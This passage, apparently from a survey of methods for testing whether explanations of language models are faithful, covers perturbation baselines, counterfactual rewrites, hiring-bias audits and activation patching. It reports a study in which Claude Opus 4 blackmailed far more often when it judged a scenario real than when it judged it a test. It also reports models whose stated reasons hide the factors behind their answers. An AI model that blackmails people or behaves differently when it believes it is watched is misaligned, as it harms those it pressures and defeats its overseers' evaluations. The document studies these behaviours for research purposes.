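The replacement method changes the result most for Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs. Its attention scores look the most faithful of any model's with deletion and the least faithful with borrowed tokens. Its gradient scores hardly change (83.7 and 83.4 per cent), so the replacement method also determines whether attention or gradients look better for this model. Qwen's result on the same task stays near 77 per cent.

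Most of the differences are much smaller. On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases. The median difference was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6, with the one result for Llama-3.2 accounting for nearly half of the mean. On full film reviews, borrowed tokens gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for both Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while borrowed tokens keep its length. Switching methods moved five of the 28 cases across the 55 per cent threshold that they use for positive evidence.

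Other choices can matter as much as the replacement method. Rewording the prompt for GPT-2 on film sentences changed attention's win rate from as low as 43.4 per cent to as high as 72.7 per cent, a range of 29.3 points, compared with the 8-point difference between the two replacement methods.

The replacement can also change which attribution method scores best, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found for an instruction-tuned model and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports for image models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found in *Jacobian Scopes* that this depended on the model. They ranked tokens with five attribution methods, replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent with zeros, and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. They then repeated the test with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in a batch of texts. The methods kept much the same order on LLaMA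 and Qwen models. But for Gemma-3 4B on translation, the method that came last with zeros came first with padding, and the one that had come first tied for last.

### Random baselines

Comparing attributions with random tokens is an older idea than ICE. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* credits Samek and colleagues with a 2017 test based on the assumption that removing important tokens should harm a model more than removing random ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, showed why the comparison is needed. They tested classifiers on texts from a different source than the classifiers' training data, and in many cases sufficiency and comprehensiveness were higher than on familiar texts. The scores of random attributions rose too, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were more faithful.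 In one case, random tokens had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, and three of the five attribution methods scored between 0.22 and 0.27. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on such texts only if it beats random choice.

ICE found many attributions that did not beat random sets of words. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 per cent, and 14 of these used gradients. On some film sentences, the gradient method for Llama-3.1 selected "a" but not adjectives like "gorgeous", and these selections beat none of the random sets. Some of the 18 combinations may not be worse than chance, because nine had win rates between 45 and 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other results extend about 2 to 5 points either side.

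They also applied raw scores and win rates to reasoning steps from ten larger models. The two measures gave different results in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score passed while the win rate failed. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95, but the selected steps beat only 19 per cent of random selections. The exact count depends on the pass thresholds, here 0.5 for the raw score and 55 per cent for the win rate, but a win rate of 19 per cent would fail under any reasonable threshold.

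A random baseline is therefore a good defence against mistaking general damage for faithfulness. Because the random sets also produce strange text, the baseline cancels the effect of that text, but only if removing any set of tokens does equal damage. Otherwise, it may still be necessary to retrain a copy of the model, as F-Fidelity does, or to correct the model's outputs for missingness bias.

An invented classifier rates "The acting in the film was superb" as positive and uses only the word "superb". Removing that word lowers the output by 0.40 because information is lost, while removing any other word loses no information. Every removal also lowers the output a little because it damages the sentence. This second drop is 0.10 for every word in one version of the example, and in the other it is 0.15 for the content words ("acting", "film" and "superb") and 0.05 for the rest.

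| Word removed | Lost information | Total fall, equal damage | Total fall, unequal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "acting" or "film" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "The", "in", "the" or "was" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Suppose an attribution method wrongly highlights "film". With equal damage, removing "film" never lowers the output more than removing one of the other six words, so the baseline reveals the mistake. With unequal damage, removing "film" lowers the output more than removing any of the four function words. Its win rate is then 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent, and ICE would classify the highlighting as faithful even though the classifier doesn't use the word. An attribution method could pass such a test just by highlighting nouns and adjectives.

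One solution would be to draw the random words from the same class. "Film" beats neither of the other two content words, so its win rate would fall to zero. Matching words by class would make the comparison fairer, though position and rarity could still cause differences in damage.

It is hard to tell whether real models behave like the second version, because nobody can observe the damage separately from the lost information. ICE contains one strong hint. On 100 film sentences, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8 per cent with deletion, but only 12.9 per cent when unknown-word tokens filled the gaps and 13.4 per cent with padding tokens. The rate should have stayed near 60 per cent if the fillers had harmed every set equally, or been near 50 if they had turned the output into pure noise. A rate of 13 per cent suggests that the harm depended on which tokens remained, and was greater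 when attention had chosen them than when they were random.

Even equal damage makes attribution methods hard to compare when it is large. For Gemma-3 1B on translation, Liu and colleagues found that replacing random tokens with zeros did 29 per cent as much harm as replacing those chosen by the best attribution method. With padding tokens, the figure was 82 per cent, and the five attribution methods, which had differed clearly with zeros, became almost indistinguishable. If replacing any tokens badly disrupts the model, replacing the important ones can do little further harm. The random baseline at least reveals this problem, because its score comes so close to the others.

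### When two replacement methods agree

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two replacement methods. They treat agreement between them as strong evidence and the size of any disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They checked this on cases where they considered the right verdict known. In four film sentences, gradients had highlighted a word like "a", and both methods gave a win rate of 0 per cent. In two other cases, which they describe as faithful, both gave more than 77 per cent.

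The two positive cases add little, since the only evidence Basu and Chakraborty offer that the attributions were faithful is their high win rates. The four negative cases rest on the assumption that a model cannot depend on "a" when rating a film. That assumption is reasonable, but it means judging the attributions by how sensible they look to people. Planted causes, like the hidden instructions in the ContextCite experiments, would be a better check.

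Basu and Chakraborty's results for GPT-2 also include a counterexample to the rule about agreement. Unknown-word tokens and padding tokens agreed to within half a point for attention (12.9 and 13.4 per cent) and for gradients (22.0 and 21.6 per cent). Under the rule, this would be strong evidence that both attributions are much worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty instead conclude that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs, and they leave masking out of their main experiments. Their conclusion seems right, and it implies that two replacement methods can agree because they share a flaw.

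Deletion and borrowed tokens may also share flaws. Both alter about four-fifths of the tokens and leave the highlighted words without a grammatical sentence around them. In the invented example, filling the gap left by "film" with a borrowed word could easily do more damage than filling the gap left by "the", so "film" would pass under both methods. Agreement between methods is more convincing when their weaknesses differ. For example, deleting one word can break the grammar, while a language model's replacement can add meaning or restore what was removed. If a word scores highly under both, neither weakness is likely to explain the score.

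Disagreement between the two methods is also ambiguous. One replacement may damage the text more, but the methods also make different comparisons. Deletion compares the highlighted words with random words on their own, whereas borrowed tokens surround both with other content. In the sentence-pair task, the borrowed words could suggest a relation between the sentences that competes with the original one. Perhaps the words highlighted by Llama-3.2's attention are sufficient by themselves but easily outweighed by others. The 44-point gap would then reflect a real property of the model, and averaging the two win rates would hide it.

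### Scores on different scales

Some tests give one attribution method an advantage by letting it keep more text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in two tests from 2024. These tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise set its embedding to zero. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one, so the first will usually reproduce the original output better.

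Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average chance of keeping a token equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ between 0 and 1. This makes different methods keep the same amount of text, as ICE does with random sets of equal size. Some embeddings in the model's input are still zero, so the input remains off-distribution.

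Comparisons between models have a further problem, because the best achievable score differs from one model to another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied a common measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It removes the $N$ tokens of a text one after another, in an order $r$, and averages the fall in output over all the steps:

$$\text{AOPC}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus \{r_1, \dots, r_i\})\bigr]$$

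Removing the highest-scored tokens first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scored first gives a version of sufficiency.

In one of their examples, two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, and they are the correct attribution for both. Removing the inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, which counts as a better score. Sufficiency is also worse for the first model, at 0.50 against 0.35. The first model gets worse scores only because it relies on more inputs.

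The best possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how inputs interact. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one has no effect, which lowers the best score. If the model needs both, removing one destroys the prediction. In two otherwise identical models, the best score was 0.6 when either word was enough and 0.925 when both were needed.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and text:

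$$\text{normalised AOPC}(r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}(r) - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both correct attributions in the example then score 1 for comprehensiveness. The limits also vary widely between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

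Normalising the scores changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on news topics, the rank correlation between the original and normalised scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods. Someone who only wants to choose an attribution method for one model can probably skip normalisation, which requires a search over the $N!$ possible orders of a text's $N$ tokens. An approximate search that kept only the five most promising orders at each step took about a minute for a 100-token text with BERT, but it had to keep 1,000 for the news classifiers.

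Edin and colleagues list eleven studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues, that compared such scores across models without normalising them. Their point suggests that training on gaps may also have made many explanations score worse because the model came to rely on more words, which can worsen both sufficiency and comprehensiveness even if the explanations are just as faithful as before.

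Normalisation doesn't correct for strange text either, because the lowest and highest values come from the same masked inputs. A search for the order that lowers the output fastest may find fragments that the model handles badly, as may have happened in the searches by Hase and colleagues. A normalised score of 0.8 therefore places an attribution between the worst and best orders for one replacement method, and another method would have different limits.

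## Tests that change a fact, such as a name

Changing a fact can leave a text fluent, whereas deleting words often damages it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Sex affected the answer, but the model never mentioned it in its explanations.

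Both versions are questions that somebody might ask, so this test avoids the worst problems with strange text. The edit must still change only the intended fact, and the prompt must resemble those the model receives in use.

### Estimating the effect of a concept

Swapping "man" and "woman" is easy, but many facts are spread across a text. A restaurant review can convey bad service through a rude waiter, a long wait and a forgotten drink. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, therefore ask a language model to rewrite the whole review. They call a fact like the quality of service a concept, and the rewritten text approximates a counterfactual, the review as it would have been if the service had been good. If $x'$ is the rewritten text, the estimated effect of the change is

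$$f(x') - f(x)$$

In the main experiments, $f$ returns five probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect of an edit is a list of five changes in probability. An edit might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter".

The rewriting model also needs instructions on what to keep the same. Gat and colleagues base these on a diagram of which concepts influence which. The model must hold fixed any concept that could distort the comparison, but it may include the consequences of the change. For instance, better service might also have made the restaurant seem more pleasant. Including that in the rewrite gives the total effect of service, and excluding it gives the direct effect. Replacing a single token requires no such diagram, because it changes only the input to the model being explained.

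Gat and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand to change the food, service, ambiance or noise. They compared the effects estimated from a model's rewrites with those from the human edits, for five models that predict star ratings. They also tried real reviews from other customers in place of the rewrites. The table shows the average error, where 0 is perfect agreement.

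| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review, chosen by a trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review that matches on the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random real review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

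The real reviews were the most natural texts in the comparison but gave the worst estimates. They differ from the original in dishes, style and length as well as in the concept under study. A good test therefore needs a narrow edit at least as much as it needs natural text.

Gat and colleagues also prove that counterfactual methods are order-faithful, meaning they rank one concept above another exactly when its average causal effect is larger. A method that uses only observed data can get the order wrong because of a hidden common cause. But the proof assumes that rewritten texts produce, on average, the same prediction as the true intervention, which a real rewriting model may not achieve.

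### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues used such rewrites to check whether models give their real reasons. For each concept $C$ in a question, they measure two things. The causal effect is the average distance between the model's answers to the original question $x$ and to the $K$ versions in which $C$ has changed:

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x^{(k)})\;\|\;p(y \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

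The explanation-implied effect of a concept $C$ is the share of the model's explanations that cite $C$ as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this share and the concept's actual effect on the answer, computed across the concepts in a question. A model therefore scores well if its explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence its answer.

Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the concepts and write the counterfactuals. They tested 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version of each question. The brackets show 90 per cent credible intervals.

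| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions are more revealing. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and it always cited what the men were doing. But changing their tasks had an effect of only 0.03, while changing their wealth, which it never cited, had an effect of 0.64. When their wealth wasn't mentioned, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, so mentioning wealth had apparently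 made it more cautious.

A model can also score high while its explanations usually omit a factor that affected its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 and the model cited it in only 2 per cent of its explanations. The score was high because the model always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect.

These results are only as good as the rewrites, and Matton and colleagues give examples of several kinds of error:

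- **Incomplete edits:** GPT-4o removed a patient's sex by deleting "man" but left "he" and "his" in the text. A small effect would then reveal nothing about whether sex matters.
- **Edits that change too much:** When asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, it swapped their sexes too. When removing a patient's vital signs, it also removed his body mass index.
- **Incoherent results:** It deleted an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass".

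The second kind of error is particularly hard to notice because the edited text reads well and the measured effect of race includes the effect of sex.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent hidden influences instead of measuring them. A model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then deletes from the question every concept that the explanation didn't credit with influencing the answer, and the first model answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier reply. If the explanation didn't credit gender, for example, and the second model removed every trace of it, the final answer can't depend on gender.

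They first tested this on multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, using only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between effects and stated reasons rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore hints raised it only to about 0.5 and 0.6. But a hint is easy to delete because it is usually a separate sentence.

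On 100 social-bias questions, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B. It hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B, and the intervals overlapped for all three models. Qwen3.5-9B's explanations cited different concepts each time it answered, so the method deleted different text each time. The method also changes the answer to fit the explanation, which may be what an employer wants but doesn't explain the original answer.

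Luo and colleagues had to make the social-bias questions less natural to edit them reliably. The answer options originally described people with phrases like "The Latino teenager", so changing a concept could also change the options. They replaced these descriptions with "Person 1" and "Person 2", which produced strings of short statements like "Person 1 is a man." One example answer in their instructions for removing the concept of wealth begins "A man and a man were both signed up", which is grammatical, but hardly anyone would write it.

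### Hiring audits

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers who tried this on language models found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether the instruction still works in more realistic prompts.

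Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over all four. To make the prompts more realistic, they added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page, such as Meta's. In some tests they also told the model that there were more than 200 applicants for 10 interviews and that it should accept only about the top 10 per cent.

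With the simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. Adding the details about Meta raised the racial gap to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. Asking these three models for a short chain of thought before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included the selective limit. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The largest differences were about 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks removed the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

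The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's name, but race and gender never came up in its reasoning. It accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and rejected one called Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. In both cases, its reasoning included the candidate's long experience, military background and poorly formatted résumé.

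The extra details also made some models more selective, so they may have exposed an existing bias rather than increased it. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of candidates with the simple prompt and 40 per cent with a realistic one, and a slight preference can change decisions only about borderline candidates. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100 and a certain name adds 2 points. If 1 per cent of résumés fall within 2 points below the pass mark, the name raises the acceptance rate by 1 percentage point, but if a stricter pass mark puts 10 per cent of résumés there, the same preference raises it by 10 points. Either way, the simple prompt did not reveal a difference that could affect real applicants.

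Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on many more candidates but with a much sparser prompt. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings, giving 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. The prompt gave the firm, job title, location and date, followed by the candidate's profile as structured data, and the model had to answer with only "yes" or "no". The table shows results for six of the models. The share of pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions is calculated from the published counts.

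| Model | Gap in favour of White names, in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour White names. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points a large field experiment found among American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear gap, though two of the nine results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of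 models, but only one model represents the earlier generation.

### A natural edit in an unnatural prompt

Changing "Todd" to "Tamika" is a natural edit in any of these prompts, but the rest of the prompt can still be unlike what an employer would use. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word decision without supplying a job description, which few employers would do. Such a prompt may resemble the training data, but it is off-distribution for a hiring tool. The small gaps in the 2026 audit therefore don't show that the same models would be nearly fair in real use. Karvonen and Marks found that changing the answer format alone could make a gap appear or disappear, though their prompts also mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

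A sparse prompt may also look like a test. Karvonen and Marks point out that if a model identifies a test, its answers may not show whether it is fair in general or only during tests, but they did not measure the effect. In 2025, Anthropic studied a different behaviour by putting Claude Opus 4 in a blackmail scenario like the one in *Thought Branches* and telling it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the decision, since whatever led the model to call the situation a test could also have made it less likely to blackmail. Matched résumés don't rule out test-specific behaviour, because both copies appear in the same test-like prompt. An auditor could add or remove signs of a test and see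 whether the gap between the names changes.

### When any change of name matters

GPT-oss-120b treated Black and White names almost equally on average, but it gave different decisions in 11.7 per cent of pairs. Of these, 1,382 favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black one, so an audit that compared only averages would miss the differences. But a different decision doesn't necessarily mean that the model reacted to race, because another name from the same group, or a second run, might also have changed the answer.

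Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, ran each prompt twice with the same name to measure this. They had four models summarise artificial résumés for recruiters, which produced 982,656 summaries. The names on the résumés suggested White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men or women. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the candidate suited the job.

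The factual sentences stayed largely the same when the name changed. In the fourth sentence, the three open models produced large differences in wording more often when the name changed than when they were given the same prompt twice. One model described a candidate for chief executive as having "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. GPT-4o-mini's wording varied only slightly more between names than between runs of the same prompt.

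Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate the candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini rated the résumés directly, its scores for the same candidate under eight different names differed by at least 2 points in 5.4 per cent of cases. When it saw only the fourth sentence, written by a Gemma model, this rose to 14.0 per cent, but no group had a consistent advantage. Comparing group averages would therefore not have revealed the greater instability.

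Most of the large differences occurred where the model's output was unstable even without a name change. Among the cases where the fourth sentence shifted unusually far when the name changed, 72 to 88 per cent also shifted unusually far between two runs with the same name. If the two kinds of shift were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20 per cent. A single changed sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model responded to race, even though the edit was exact and the text fluent.

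Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, used another control, replacing a name with one from the same group. They tested four models that rank résumés by similarity to a job posting. Changing the race or gender that a name suggested pushed a résumé out of the top five 45.75 per cent of the time on average. Replacing a White woman's name with another White woman's name, for example, had a very similar effect. For one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed résumés from the top five 72.76 per cent of the time. These changes serve as controls, as random words do in tests of attribution.

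A consistent difference between groups may not be due to race or gender alone, because names can also signal age, class and region, as Seshadri and colleagues note. They used 100 first names per group, which reduces the influence of any one name but not of associations that most names in a group share. Karvonen and Marks replaced the name with membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models again favoured the candidates with the Black affiliation. Colleges differ in prestige as well as race, but names and colleges have different associations besides race, so a similar result from both makes race a more likely explanation. A developer trying to correct the model needs to separate these associations, but an employer who only wants to know whether a name changes the decision doesn't.

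## Whether a change in output reveals the computation

Running a model on altered text can show that a name changes a hiring decision, but it is less suited to showing how, because programs that work differently can respond identically to the same edits. Sun points out that nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision, so researchers judge explanations with proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

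### When either of two clues is enough

Suppose a spam filter flags any email that contains a suspicious link or the phrase "free money". For an email with both, let $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and let removing a clue set its value to 0. The filter computes $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, so the leave-one-out scores are

$$a_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0, \qquad a_2 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$$

Both clues score zero, although the filter would not have flagged an email with neither. For the Shapley value, whichever clue comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing:

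$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The zeros are correct in the sense that neither clue was necessary. The mistake would be to conclude that neither contributed. The Shapley value avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show how the clues combine:

| The filter's output | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if either clue is present | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
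| 1 if both clues are present | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| The average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Computing both kinds of score is enough to tell these three filters apart, but some differences between filters never affect the output. Suppose one filter looks for the link first and stops if it finds one, while another looks for the phrase first and stops if it finds that. When an email contains both clues, the first filter never checks for the phrase and the second never checks for the link. The two filters still return the same answer for every possible email, so no edit, natural or unnatural, can separate them. Models that agree only on natural data differ on some unnatural input, but telling these two filters apart requires looking inside the program.

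*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents. If a retrieved document was also in the training data, the model can answer from the document or from memory, and the answer looks the same either way. Deleting the document then changes little. ContextCite would give the document a low score, which correctly predicts the effect of deletion but doesn't show that the model ignored the document. Yu and colleagues compare the model's internal states with and without the document, and find that the difference depends on whether the document was in the training data. They don't claim that this identifies the source of any single answer.

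### When the altered input takes a different path

An edit can also change which parts of the model are used. In mixture-of-experts language models, layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If the input changes, the router may select different experts, so the altered run may use parts of the model that played no role in the original run.

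In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much this matters for Integrated Gradients in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B. The reference input was embeddings of zeros, and the scores should add up to the change in output between the reference and the real input. The residual is the size of any mismatch, as a percentage of that change.

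An invented example shows how switching experts creates a residual. Let the embedding be a single number $e$ that moves from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the router uses expert A, which returns $0.2e$, and above 0.5 it uses expert B, which returns $0.6 + 0.2e$. The output rises from 0 to 0.8. The gradient is 0.2 on both sides of the switch, so the score is 0.2. The score omits the other 0.6, which comes from the jump between experts, so the residual is 75 per cent of the total change.

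Across 60 questions, the median residual was 121 per cent with 50 steps and 47 per cent with 200. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because a coarse sum can overshoot. Nguyen then fixed the routing to the experts used for the real input. This lowered the median to 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200, and reduced the residual on all 60 questions with 50 steps and on 57 with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, unstable residuals. Fixing the experts changed these substantially, but they did not settle at a low value.

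The altered inputs in this experiment were partial embeddings, which no text produces, so the figures don't show how often deleting a word changes the experts. Fixing the experts also changes what the scores explain. In the example, with expert B fixed, the output goes from 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.2 explains this change exactly but leaves out the 0.6 that came from selecting expert B. If a word matters mainly because it makes the router select a certain expert, scores computed with fixed routing will miss its main effect.

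Scores can be good at predicting which text affects the output even when the residual is large and they account badly for what happens between input and output. In a deletion test, removing tokens in order of their scores did more damage than removing them in random order for 91 per cent of the outputs tested. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well the scores did.

### What an attribution has to specify

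Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a language model has no fixed meaning until someone states five things, which together make up an "attribution contract". One of the paper's examples is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A contract for explaining the last word might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The number to explain | The log-probability of "noir" |
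| What stays fixed | The words already written, "Le chien est" |
| The output to explain | The word "noir" |
| How the model generates text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| What can receive credit | The words of the prompt |

If only words in the prompt can receive credit for "noir", "black" gets most of it. If the words the model has already written can receive credit too, they get most of it, because "Le chien est" makes an adjective like "noir" likely. Both sets of scores are correct, but only the first shows which part of the prompt mattered.

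On 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the credit and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The question also influenced those earlier words, so these shares don't show that it had less influence than the model's own writing. When Nguyen held the earlier words fixed, about half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens changed. Even explaining a word's log-probability instead of its logit reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two orderings.

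The contract also determines how to test the scores. The test should change only the parts that can receive credit, keep the rest fixed and measure the same number. This makes clear which effect a score measures, but not which contract to use, and even a well-specified effect doesn't describe the computation.

### Intervening inside the model

Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead of its input text. An experimenter runs the model on "The queen from Paris said that", which it continues with "she", and saves part of its internal state. The experimenter runs it again on "The king from Paris said that" and replaces the same part of the state with the saved values. If the model now writes "she", the replaced part presumably carried the information about gender. Both prompts are ordinary text, but the combined internal state may be one that no text produces.

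Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with a circle. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, and natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

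$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

Each number is normal by itself, but the combination lies about 41 per cent too far out. This is the same problem as the husband who has never married, but inside the model. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape for which this problem can't occur is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one number can occur with any value of the others.

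They also measured three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two groups of states.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rebuild a state from a set of learned features.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns which directions in the state to swap so that the output changes as expected.

With all three, the altered states were further from natural states than natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that some differences are harmless, so this doesn't make the methods or their findings wrong. For example, if later layers multiply the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes.

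In what they call pernicious cases, the patch produces the expected output through a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network with three units whose activity adds up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to the states of class B, which should turn them into class A states.

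| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the first patch had revealed how the network recognises class A.

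A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the context supplies another number, and the same patch gives the expected answer as long as that number is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the patched network chooses a third class. On natural states, the network never chooses that class while the number is below 1. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

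As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. Let $\hat h$ be the patched state and $h^*$ the average of natural states that already have the intended properties. The method then minimises

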